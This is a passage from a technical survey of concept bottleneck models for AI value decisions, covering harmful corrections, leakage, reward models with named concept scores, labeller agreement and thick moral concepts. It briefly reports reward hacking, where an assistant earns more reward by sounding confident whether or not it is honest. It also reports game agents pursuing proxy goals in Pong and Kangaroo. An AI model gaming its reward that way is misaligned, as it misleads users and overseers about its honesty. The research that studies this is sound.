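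They prove that harm can exceed any number you choose, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as you like. In the proof, correcting one fact corrupts another. In the assistant example, suppose the model scores the case for disclosure, adding 1 point if the colleague consented and 10 points if the person asking is at risk of infection. Infection risk is not a named concept. The unlabeled unit is 1 if infection risk differs from the consent score and 0 if they match, so the head works out infection risk by comparing the unit with the consent score.

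Suppose the colleague consented and the person asking is at risk, so the right answer is 11. The encoder wrongly scores consent at 0, which makes the unlabeled unit 1.

- Before the correction, the head has a consent score of 0 and a unit that indicates a difference, so it infers that there is a risk. It outputs 0 + 10 = 10, which is off by 1.
- After the correction, the consent score is 1 and the unit still indicates a difference, so the head infers that there is no risk. It outputs 1 + 0 = 1, which is off by 10.

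If infection risk is worth b points and a share p of the consent scores are wrong, the average squared error is p before the corrections and b²p afterwards, so the harm is (b² − 1)·p. With b = 10 and p = 0.01, the harm is 0.99, but the model is only 0.08 bits short of sufficiency if consent and infection risk are independent coin flips. A smaller p brings the model closer to sufficiency, and a larger b can keep the harm the same.

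This result holds only if the output has no upper limit. For a choice between refusing and disclosing, with hard scores, a correction has no effect unless a score was wrong, so corrections can't raise the error rate by more than the share of requests with a wrong score. This limit offers little reassurance to the person making the corrections, because in the sarcasm example every correction of a wrong score produces a wrong decision.

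### Correcting some scores and leaving others

People who face 50 scores will usually correct only a few, so partial harm is the more practical concern. It can occur without any side channel. Suppose the whole office knows about the illness, so that disclosing it to a client breaches no privacy, but it would still harm the colleague, who has not consented. The assistant should refuse. The encoder gets both harm and privacy breach wrong, and in the original head the two errors offset each other:

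| Corrected | Harm | Privacy breach | Consent | Refusal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Privacy breach only | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |

If a person corrects only the privacy score, the assistant discloses. L_int, the loss from the argument for benign leakage, trains the model only on cases like the bottom row, where every concept is correct.

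Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss that covers the steps in between. During training, they pick a random set S of concepts to correct and then one further concept i, and penalise any increase in the loss from correcting i:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss with S and i corrected − loss with S corrected)

This penalty can change the head and the unlabeled units but not the concept scores, because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by making its scores less accurate.

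They first trained 10,500 small models on artificial data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 unnamed ones, then tried correcting the named concepts in all 120 possible orders. Without either extra loss, 84% of the orders were harmful at some point. L_int removed the endpoint harm but left partial harm, and adding L_mono reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. Harmful orders were more common when the decision depended more on the unnamed concepts.

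The second experiment used bird photographs, with 80 lists of 50 attributes and 32 unlabeled units. In models trained without L_int or L_mono, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the 512 sampled correction orders still passed through a state worse than making no corrections. Adding L_mono reduced this share to 51.4% and the largest partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. All three kinds of model identified about 78% of the birds before corrections.

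These average harms are small. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right species, so a rise of 0.0198 means this probability typically falls by about 2% of its value. Any rise in loss above a hundred-millionth also counts toward the percentages of harmful orders. The probability may have fallen much more for some birds, but the averages don't show this.

The improvement of 0.0019 is more troubling, because it means correcting all 50 scores hardly helped. Noisy labels may be partly responsible, since the experiment used the labels for individual photographs rather than the cleaner majority label for each species. The corrections also came in random order, whereas a person would probably start with the scores that looked wrong.

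### Concepts that change together

Setting consent to 1 in the first example left the privacy breach score unchanged. When correcting one concept doesn't update related ones, a person has to correct those too, which is laborious. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that raising a plain bottleneck's accuracy from 68% to 90% took about 13 corrections per bird photograph. They add a small network that uses the corrected scores to revise only the scores a person has not set. Developers can train it on the usual concept labels and attach it to a finished model. In some tests it reduced the number of corrections needed for a given accuracy by more than 70%.

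Vandenhirtz and colleagues' stochastic model uses a normal distribution for the same purpose. When a person corrects one concept, the model shifts the other concepts by the formula given earlier for Marcou and colleagues' residual model, which extends the stochastic model.

Suppose consent has a logit of −2.2 and privacy breach a logit of 2.2, each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.8. If a person corrects consent by setting its logit to the 95th percentile value of 3, the logit rises by 5.2, which lowers the privacy breach logit by about 4.2. The privacy breach score falls from 0.9 to 0.12, even though the person changed only the consent score.

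A jump of this size can override what the encoder detected about privacy. If the percentile moved the consent logit away from the corrected label, the privacy logit would also move the wrong way. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore allow the inserted logit to move only towards the corrected label, and only within a 99% confidence region around the prediction. In this example, the consent logit could rise by at most 2.58 when the model updates the other concepts, and the privacy breach score would fall to 0.53. The head still receives a value of 1 for consent.

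This design identified 69.9% of the birds before any corrections, compared with 67.7% for a hard bottleneck that ignores correlations. It also gained more from the first few corrections than hard, autoregressive and concept embedding models did.

Automatic updates rely on correlations in the training data, so they can be wrong in cases where those correlations don't hold. If most disclosures with consent in the training data were harmless, confirming consent will also lower the harm score, even for a colleague who agreed to something that will hurt them. The person making the correction may never look at the harm score. In Marcou and colleagues' tests on animal photographs, the first few corrections made the model's concept scores slightly worse overall before further corrections improved them, which is some evidence of this problem.

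### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

A person's help is most valuable when the input is unlike anything in the training data, for example when an x-ray is noisy but a doctor can still read it. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested this by adding specks of noise to photographs and then correcting the concepts. On the birds with all 112 concepts, the results differed between two of their models, a plain bottleneck and one with a side channel in which a second predictor uses the network's general features.

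| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 71.0% | 98.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% |
| With second predictor | 71.8% | 88.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

A correction to a plain bottleneck inserts the same number for every input, so once every concept is corrected, the noise can no longer reach the head. But the second predictor still works from the noisy photograph, so its contribution stays wrong. Concept embedding models have the same weakness, because a correction selects the vector for "present", which the network computed from the noisy input. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

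They propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that knows only those concepts. For example, if a person tells the assistant that the colleague has consented, its decisions should be at least as good as those of someone who knew only about the consent, even if the request is oddly worded.

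To meet the standard, they designed a model that gives each concept two fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and adds a part that depends on the input. For the "present" vector this gives

c⁺ = fixed vector + (1 − H(ĉ))·r⁺(x)

where H(ĉ) is the uncertainty of the concept score in bits. A score of 0.99 lets through 92% of the input-dependent part r⁺(x), a score of 0.9 lets through 53%, and a score of 0.5 lets through none. This works because the encoder's scores were much less certain on noisy photographs.

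On noisy animal photographs with few named concepts, correcting this model gave accuracies up to about 48% better than correcting a concept embedding model. On clean photographs it was at worst about 2% less accurate. It met the standard on most tasks but fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on a face dataset. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute both shortfalls to noisy concept labels, and labels for harm or fairness may well be noisier. The design also depends on the encoder being uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, so an assistant that misread a new kind of request with full confidence would let the input-dependent part through.

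### Whether people decide better

In most of these experiments, a computer supplied the true labels. A person has to notice that a score is wrong, and can also change one that was right. Bogani and colleagues examined what people do with editable scores in two studies, the one on fraudulent emails described earlier and another in which 342 people sorted photographs into two species of sparrow. Both used the same set-up, with a model that was right on eight items in ten. In each study, some participants could edit the six yes-or-no concepts and see how the verdict changed.

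Participants identified 73% of the sparrows without help, 79% with the verdict alone, 82% with the concepts and 83% with editable concepts. Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, but not significantly better than the group that saw only the verdict. On the emails, people who could edit the concepts were right 83% of the time, the same as people who could see the concepts but not edit them.

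About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy with editable sparrow concepts to 86%, a barely significant improvement over the verdict alone (p = 0.049). Those who edited may simply have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the gain, because excluding people who never edited made no difference on the emails.

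| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items with a change | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items without a change | 83% | 79% |

People were more likely to change a wrong concept than a right one, but most concepts in a good model are right to begin with. At the rates at which people changed right and wrong email concepts, and assuming every change was final, they would have introduced more errors than they removed if fewer than 29% of the concepts were wrong. For sparrows, the threshold is about 13%. This may help explain why editing was associated with better decisions on the sparrows but not on the emails, where the concepts were partly subjective. Values such as harm and fairness seem more like the email concepts.

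People might do better with advice on which scores to check. Shen and colleagues tested this on news articles and restaurant reviews that a model had misclassified, after three PhD students had labeled the concepts by hand. Checks recommended by their decision trees fixed the errors in fewer rounds than random checks did, while checks recommended from a linear head's weights did worse than random ones. One reviewer praised the food and service but found the music too loud and gave four stars, while the model predicted five. The model had put too much emphasis on "customer expectations", which the review didn't mention, and one correction fixed the rating. Every text in the test had been misclassified, so the experiment couldn't measure how often corrections make a right answer wrong.

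### Errors of fact and differences in priority

Anyone can check whether a review mentions the customer's expectations, but a dispute about values may not be about facts. If someone finds the colleague's signed agreement, the consent score that led the assistant to refuse was wrong and should be corrected. But someone who accepts every score and thinks harm counts for too much is disputing a weight, as the lawyer mentioned earlier was. To satisfy that person, a developer would have to lower harm's weight in the decision head from 2.0.

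Halving either the weight (to 1.0) or the harm score (to 0.35) lowers the refusal probability for this request from 0.82 to 0.69. But halving the score records a false estimate of harm and doesn't affect the next request, while halving the weight keeps the estimate and changes every later decision. For example, the halved weight lowers the refusal probability from 0.73 to 0.50 for a disclosure that is certain to do harm but breaches no privacy, if the colleague has not consented.

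Correction experiments keep the head fixed, insert the true labels, and check the decisions against known right answers. They don't test changes to the weights, so a model could pass every correction test and still respond badly to a new weight. Someone with different priorities disagrees with some of the known answers, so those answers can't serve as the standard for judging a weight change.

A side channel makes this more likely, because it was trained on decisions that reflect the old priorities. Suppose the unlabeled units also detect harm and contribute up to 1.0 to the refusal logit, on top of the 2.0 from the named concept. A developer who sets the named concept's weight to zero, expecting the assistant to ignore harm, would leave a third of harm's influence in place.

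Some disagreements are about what a value means, such as whether embarrassment counts as harm. Overwriting a score settles such a disagreement for only one request, and a developer who wanted to settle it for all requests would have to relabel the training examples and retrain the encoder. Some apparent mistakes in the email study may have been disagreements of this sort. A participant who removed "time pressure" from an email might have read the email correctly but had a different idea of what counts as pressure.

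## Reward models that score named values, and who labels the values

When a reward model scores a concept, a disagreement about what that concept means can affect everything the finished assistant writes, because training pushes the assistant towards high-scoring answers. In a simple version of this training, the language model writes several answers to each prompt and then trains on those with the highest scores.

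Users interact with the trained assistant, not the reward model. Named scores in the reward model can explain why training favoured one answer over another, but they don't explain the assistant's later decisions, because the assistant is still an ordinary network. Training can also teach the assistant to exploit flaws in the scores, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the honesty score rises a little with confident wording, the assistant can earn more reward by sounding confident, whether or not it is honest.

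### A reward made of named scores

The concept bottleneck reward model of Laguna and colleagues has two small networks that work on features from a language model. One reads the prompt and the answer and scores the answer on each of ten concepts. The other reads only the prompt and gives each concept a weight. With x for the prompt, y for the answer, c for the scores and w for the weights, the reward is

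r(x, y) = w₁(x)·c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)·c₁₀(x, y)

The difference between two answers' rewards then gives the probability that people prefer one to the other, as in the standard model.

Suppose the manager asks about the absent colleague and the assistant has written two answers. Here are invented scores for three of the ten concepts:

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
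| Weights for this prompt | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | |
| Answer that refuses | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.75 |
| Answer that discloses | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.75 |

The model prefers the refusal with a probability of 0.73. Suppose the manager words the request as routine paperwork, and the second network outputs weights of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Even if every concept score stays the same, the refusal gets 1.85 and the disclosure 2.80, and the probability of preferring the refusal falls to 0.28. The weights are therefore a side channel through which the prompt can affect the decision without going through the named concepts. They are easier to inspect than a set of unlabeled units, because a reader can see that safety counted for less, though not why. The design also allows negative weights, and a negative weight on safety would give a safer answer a lower score.

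The concept labels are relative, because the labeller compares two answers at a time and indicates which is safer, which is more honest, and so on. A high safety score therefore means only that an answer tends to win such comparisons, and both answers to a prompt could still be dangerous.

### Choosing which labels to collect

Labeling ten concepts for every pair of answers is expensive, so the model chooses which labels to ask for. Laguna and colleagues' best method, expected information gain, compares the predictions of several plausible versions of the model. With p for a version's predicted probability that the first answer is better on some concept, and H for entropy in bits, the gain is

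H(average of p) − average of H(p)

(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative.)

If one version gives a probability of 0.9 that the first answer is safer and another gives 0.1, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each version's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits, and a label would help show which version is right. If both versions give 0.5, the gain is zero, so the method selects other comparisons to label. When the comparisons are about values, the method could stop collecting labels for those that divide people evenly, because it treats lasting disagreement between people the same way as random noise.

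Laguna and colleagues tested the design on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each from a pool of 17 language models. Over five training runs, selecting concepts by expected information gain improved concept accuracy faster than random selection. Selecting the concepts with the most uncertain scores made no significant difference. Preference accuracy was similar for every method, so more accurate concept scores did not lead to better predictions of which answer was preferred.

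The paper mentions that bottleneck models can leak but does not measure leakage in its own model. The design has several features that earlier experiments linked to leakage, including joint training, scores with no upper or lower limit, and many missing concept labels.

The experiment also can't show that ten concepts are enough to explain human preferences. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers computed the preference labels as a linear combination of them, so the ten concepts were guaranteed to explain the preference labels. Most of the concepts, such as coherence, verbosity and readability, describe the quality of the writing, and only a few, such as honesty and safety, are the kind of values that could settle the manager's request.

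### ArmoRM and later designs

The main forerunner is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a gating network weights them according to the prompt. The ratings are absolute, usually on a numerical scale. They keep information that comparisons discard, because a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gets the same comparison label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

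ArmoRM's weights can't be negative and always add up to 1. An answer that beats another on every score therefore wins whatever the gate does, and the gate matters only when the scores conflict. But most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each:

adjusted score = score − λ·verbosity score

Each rating has its own λ, chosen so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. This removes the correlation only on average. A long explanation of a medical result may be more helpful because of its length, but the adjustment would still lower its score.

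On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0. An ordinary reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model scored 83.6, and one with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Named ratings therefore needn't make a reward model less accurate, but RewardBench doesn't test whether the ratings themselves are accurate. Laguna and colleagues criticise ArmoRM because its individual concepts weren't evaluated, some concept definitions are repeated, and its features come from a network already trained on the same preference data.

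Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found that ArmoRM's internal directions for four qualities overlapped, with cosine similarities from 0.34 to 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. A change along one would therefore partly be a change along the others. ArmoRM also gave higher scores to answers with a more confident tone, but this test used only two pairs of answers.

A value with a large gate weight may not have decided the outcome, since both answers can score the same on that value. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) calculates each value's contribution by multiplying its weight by the difference between the two answers' scores. If safety has a weight of 0.7 but the answers' safety scores differ by only 0.1, safety contributes 0.07. Helpfulness, with a weight of 0.3 and a difference of 0.8, contributes more, at 0.24.

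Their own model has 20 unnamed scoring units. A language model describes each unit afterwards from the ten pairs of answers to which the unit contributed most. On a set of Reddit preferences, a unit and the full model agreed about 93% of the time on pairs chosen by contribution, and about 78% on pairs chosen by weight alone. The descriptions were a rough guide to what the units did. When a language model judged whether new examples fitted a unit's description, the rank correlation between its judgments and the unit's contribution was 0.42 on Reddit and 0.36 on a larger dataset. When they reproduced the design from *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, which also names its features afterwards, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.06.

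Another design separates the preferences people share from those that vary between individuals. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) estimated a common preference direction from 941 users and compared it with 11 named concepts. The common direction aligned with seven of the concepts more closely than random directions did. A single reward for everybody would leave out each person's individual preferences, which may include how much they care about privacy.

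### The wrong concept in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of named concepts exposing a misaligned goal. It describes video game agents that choose their moves in stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and colour. The second computes relations between them, such as distance and speed. A decision tree then uses those relations to pick a move, so a person can trace any decision. On nine Atari games, these agents did about as well as ordinary deep networks or slightly better.

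In Pong, a player moves a paddle to meet a ball. The tree showed that the agent mostly used the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The game's programmed opponent follows the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent's scores fell to the level of random play. Ordinary deep agents failed in the same way, although maps of which parts of the screen influenced their actions had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained again, and the new agent could play with the opponent visible or invisible.

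In the game Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues' agent learned to punch monkeys. Removing a concept would not have fixed this, because the score rewarded that behavior. When they added a reward based on the distance to the baby, the agent completed the level.

Both repairs required someone who knew the goal of the game. They also required reliable concepts, which in the main experiments were nearly perfect object positions taken from the game's memory. A developer who found that a reward model used "confidence" in place of "honesty" could try the same repair, but would need an honesty score that people accepted as correct.

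### Values from psychology

A developer who doesn't want to invent a list of values can borrow one from psychology. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values in 1992 and arranged them in a circle. Going around the circle, they are universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, which is next to universalism. Neighbouring values express similar motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, benevolence and universalism, which concern the welfare of others, lie opposite power and achievement. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses the ten values to turn each person's answers to the World Values Survey into ten numbers.

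Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. It is the most widely used theory in research on morality in text. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveyed 92 papers in this area and found that 49 used Moral Foundations Theory and six used Schwartz's values.

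The labels in either list probably would not be enough to settle the disclosure decision. Neither list has a heading for consent or privacy. A developer could file consent under self-direction and privacy under security, but the labels still would not show how much is at stake for each person. Suppose the person asking shares an office with the colleague, who has either tuberculosis or a mild cold. In both cases, disclosing protects the person asking and hurts the colleague, so care counts both for and against it, and disclosing also overrides the colleague's own choice. The labels are the same, yet many people would disclose the tuberculosis but not the cold. Scoring how much care is at stake would help only if each person had a separate score.

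Schwartz's theory of values and Moral Foundations Theory were not designed for reward models. Schwartz holds that people everywhere recognise the same ten values but rank them differently, so ten scores produce a decision only after someone supplies a ranking. Most datasets for Moral Foundations Theory label whether a text expresses a concern for authority or care, but an assistant needs labels for whether an action respects them.

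Vida and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They criticise several papers for deriving judgments about what ought to happen from descriptive data without further justification. Both theories describe what people value, but a model that approves or refuses a request makes such a judgment. A developer could answer that the "right decision" in the training data means what most people would choose, so a descriptive theory is appropriate, but it would then matter a great deal which people are counted.

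### How far labellers agree

Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which are both 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement on values varies widely, partly because the questions differ.

In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), six experts, including anthropologists and economists, picked out the most prominent Schwartz values in 12 interviews, with an agreement alpha of 0.39. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people per text chose the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts and agreed 62% of the time (kappa 0.58). Agreement was higher in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), where two people judged whether each value was present (kappa 0.75). This suggests that people can often agree on which values are involved in a situation and still disagree about which matters most. A concept bottleneck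 could use labels of which values are present for its scores and leave the ranking to the decision head.

For moral foundations, *MoralCLIP* (2025) reports alphas from 0.18 to 0.42 on images with text. Agreement was highest for care and lowest for fairness, which is a problem for an assistant that needs a fairness score.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) provides evidence that much of the disagreement between labellers isn't random, so a developer can't simply average it away by adding more of them. The study used about 35,000 tweets that 23 trained people had labelled for the five moral foundations, with three or four people labelling most tweets. An ordinary text classifier predicted individual labels with an F1 score of 62.6 out of 100 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). Allowing for each labeller's general tendency to use some labels more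 than others raised the score to 66.8, and giving each labeller a separate way of reading the text raised it to 72.8. The labels therefore depend in a predictable way on who did the labelling, and a harm score that follows the majority would change if a different group were in the majority.

Experience also changes how people label. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) gave students and experts the same detailed instructions for spotting moralizing texts. The students marked 23% to 24% of the texts as moralizing, and the experts marked 38% on average. A developer has to decide whether the students missed cases or the experts had learned to see moralizing where most readers don't.

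### Labels from language models

Language models can label far more text than people can. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, across the labeling tasks of 14 political science papers, recent models agree with human coders on average about as well as the coders agree with each other. The models also had trouble with the same texts that divided the coders, and clearer instructions reduced disagreement among both groups.

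*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick identify moral foundations in more than 100,000 texts. The models missed 19% of the cases in which a foundation was present, while the average human labeller missed 53%. The models had more false alarms, at 16% compared with 10% for the human labeller.

These error rates depend on how the researchers defined the truth. Their statistical method assumes that each text has one true label, then estimates that label and each labeller's reliability from the pattern of answers. A labeller who sees no moral content where others do counts as having missed it. In one example, a commenter asked whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No human labeller marked any moral content, but Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority. Skorski and Landowska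 treat this as a human error, but the labellers and the model might instead differ over how much to read into a question. A model that reads more into it would give an assistant higher harm scores.

Models also make labelling errors. When one labeller rates several qualities together, a good impression of one can raise the ratings of the others, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 models that graded essays on several traits. After allowing for each essay's overall quality, the models' ratings of different traits still had an average correlation of 0.26. Trained human raters had correlations between 0 and 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another. GPT-4o rated all ten of Laguna and colleagues' concepts for each pair of answers, so its ratings of honesty and helpfulness could have influenced each other. Leakage scores wouldn't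 detect this, because they measure only the information a concept's score contains beyond its label.

*Reward Basis Decomposition* estimated six concept directions twice, each time from example texts that a different model had written in response to the same prompts. The directions differed by more than chance would explain, so the direction for a concept such as "helpfulness" depended partly on which model wrote the examples.

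Label quality varied widely between the image tasks that Debole and colleagues studied. When LLaVA, an image-and-text model, said a bird had some feature, it was right 92% of the time, though it missed about a third of the features that were there. On simple computer-generated shapes, it was right only 13% of the time. Good labels on one kind of input are therefore weak evidence that a model will label another kind well, and few developers will have expert labels for consent or fairness to check against.

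### When the label already contains the verdict

Some value words both describe an action and judge it. If someone calls a joke about a colleague's illness cruel, we learn that the joke was hurtful and that the speaker condemns it. Philosophers call such concepts thick, a term that Bernard Williams made popular in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). "Wrong" and "good" are thin, because they judge an action without describing it much.

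A thick concept can make a bottleneck look better than it is. Suppose a labeller decides whether the assistant ought to refuse each request, then marks as "cruel" the ones that ought to be refused and involve some suffering. If every request in the data involves some suffering, the label will match the verdict exactly. A model trained on it could have perfect concept accuracy and make perfect decisions. If half the requests ought to be refused, the label and a predicted score that matched it perfectly would each carry one bit of information about the decision, so the concepts-task leakage score would be 1 − 1 = 0. Changing "cruel" from 1 to 0 would reverse the decision, as expected from the concept's meaning. The model would pass all these tests, but the user would learn little more from "refused because it was cruel" than from "refused because it was wrong".

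The disclosure example has the same weakness. A labeller who thinks the colleague's office-mate ought to know about an infection may mark "no breach of privacy", reasoning that a justified disclosure isn't a breach. The decision head then has no breach to weigh against the reasons for disclosing. Another labeller may also consider the disclosure justified but still mark a breach, which the decision head can weigh.

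Whether a developer can avoid this depends partly on whether the description in a thick concept can be separated from the evaluation, which philosophers have long disputed. R. M. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), thought it could. On this kind of view, "cruel" means something like "causes suffering deliberately or with indifference", combined with condemnation, and people can agree on the description even if they disagree about the condemnation. A developer would ask labellers only whether the action causes suffering, whether the person intends it and whether it benefits the one who suffers. The decision head would supply the evaluation through its weights, where anyone could see and dispute it.

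John McDowell, in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), doubted that such a description is always available. The actions people call cruel may have nothing in common except that they strike people with a certain moral outlook as cruel. Someone who didn't understand that outlook could memorise past examples but wouldn't know how to apply the word to a new case. Dentists deliberately cause pain without being cruel, and a person can be cruel by staying silent. The description would need another clause for each exception, and McDowell argued that only someone who understands what is bad about cruelty could know which clauses to add. Hilary Putnam, who used "cruel" as a main example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), also held that the word's descriptive and evaluative parts can't be separated.

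Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka replied in "From Thick to Thin" (2009) that a thick concept can be analysed without a complete description. Calling an act cruel might mean that it is wrong because of some features of a general kind, such as those to do with suffering, without specifying which. This defends separation as a claim about meaning, but it gives a developer little help, because a labeller would still have to judge the act wrong, and decide which features make it so, before applying the word.

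In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), Pekka Väyrynen argues that the evaluation associated with a word like "lewd" is usually something speakers convey by using the word, rather than part of its meaning. People who see nothing wrong with sexually explicit displays avoid calling them lewd because doing so would suggest a disapproval they don't share. If Väyrynen is right, disagreement over such a label may reflect reluctance to use the word, and a neutral question about the same facts might produce more agreement.

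A trained encoder can learn from examples to apply "cruel" to new cases. This doesn't refute McDowell, because the examples came from people who share the moral outlook, and the encoder may have learned to predict their disapproval without finding a description free of evaluation.

A developer could test whether a particular task needs the label "cruel" in addition to the descriptive questions. One group of people would answer the descriptive questions, a second would label each case as cruel or not, and a third would make the decisions. If the descriptive answers predicted the decisions equally well with and without the label, the developer could drop it. If the label improved the predictions, it would contain either facts that the questions had missed or a moral judgment that the second and third groups shared. Reading the cases where the label changed the prediction might show which.

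Existing data give some support to asking labellers descriptive questions. In *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of public "cancelling", agreement between labellers (alpha) was 0.50 on the stance a text took but only 0.22 on whether it was acceptable. *VACS* (2026) reports alphas from 0.71 to 0.86 for five "value dimensions" defined as measurable quantities. Safety, for instance, is the proportion of steps in a piece of reasoning that satisfy the field's safety constraints. People can apply that definition consistently, but whoever wrote the list of constraints has already made the value judgment about what counts as safe.

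## Language models built with a concept layer

An assistant trained with a reward model has no named scores of its own, but a developer could build a concept layer into it so that every word it writes depends partly on named concepts.

### Why text is harder than a verdict

The assistant in the disclosure example has only two options, refusing and disclosing, but to write its answer it has to choose each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Scores for harm, privacy breach and consent may be enough to decide whether to refuse, but not whether to start the refusal with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". If the head received only those three scores, and they stayed the same throughout the answer, each token's probability would be the same at every position and the head could not form a sentence.

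A list of values is therefore far from complete for predicting the next token, which also depends on grammar, tone, people's names and whatever the assistant has just written. Labels are also harder to define. People can say whether a request involves consent, but the word "the" in the reply has no obvious consent label.

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, tested how a concept layer affects accuracy on a small version of the problem. They hid one verb in each sentence and trained a version of Qwen to predict it using only 768 learned concept units. Its first guess was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for a matched model without the concept units. The concept model did slightly better on auxiliary verbs such as "is" and "have", but worse on main verbs (38.8% against 43.4%). On average, 546 of the 768 units were active for each sentence. A similar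 model that detected toxic comments, which requires assigning only a few labels, used about 22.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, by Chung-En Sun, Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), presents an early design for whole texts, with one version for classifying text and another for writing it. In the classifier, a language model generates concepts for each class, and a linear head predicts the class from the concepts' scores. When Ranjbar and colleagues reproduced the classifier on news articles from four topics, it was 94.5% accurate, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary network.

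The text-generating version has unlabeled units beside the named ones, and the output layer uses both. As in the hybrid models for images, the unlabeled units could weaken the effect of changing a named score. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues therefore train a classifier to detect the named concepts in the unlabeled units, while training those units so that the classifier fails. Their concept sets are small and specific to each dataset, so they are too narrow for a general assistant.

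### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs, an AI company, tried the idea on a much larger scale with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues first built a general library of concepts and then trained the model to use it (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, August 2026).

The developers started with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and split them into 44 million short passages. A language model tagged each passage with its topic, purpose and tone, among other things. This produced 14 million different tags, which the developers grouped by similarity. They discarded incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then learned to assign the resulting concepts to passages and labeled the whole training corpus of more than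 a trillion tokens.

The library has 33,732 labels. About 33,606 describe content, 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and 8 are "alignment-relevant". Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, technology and social science for 15% each, and medicine for 8%, which reflects the mix of documents. Law and philosophy are also represented, so the library may well include harm, consent or fairness as topics. Madsen and colleagues set aside only the eight alignment-relevant labels for something like values, and they don't name those labels in their description of the library.

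Even a concept with the right name would differ from the scores in the disclosure example, because it would only label a passage's topic. The language model that assigned the alignment-relevant labels chose whichever categories were relevant to the passage, so a passage that condemns deception and one that practises it could both get a "deception" label. Similarly, a content concept called "informed consent" would apply whether the patient in a passage consented or refused. The assistant in the disclosure example needs to know whether the colleague agreed, which a topic label doesn't show.

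In a test of the library's names, nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in the passages assigned to each of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognizable concept in 55% of responses. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated how well several names fit the words. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. The library's names therefore describe the labeled text reasonably well, but this test didn't involve Steerling-8B's own concept scores.

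### The additive layer

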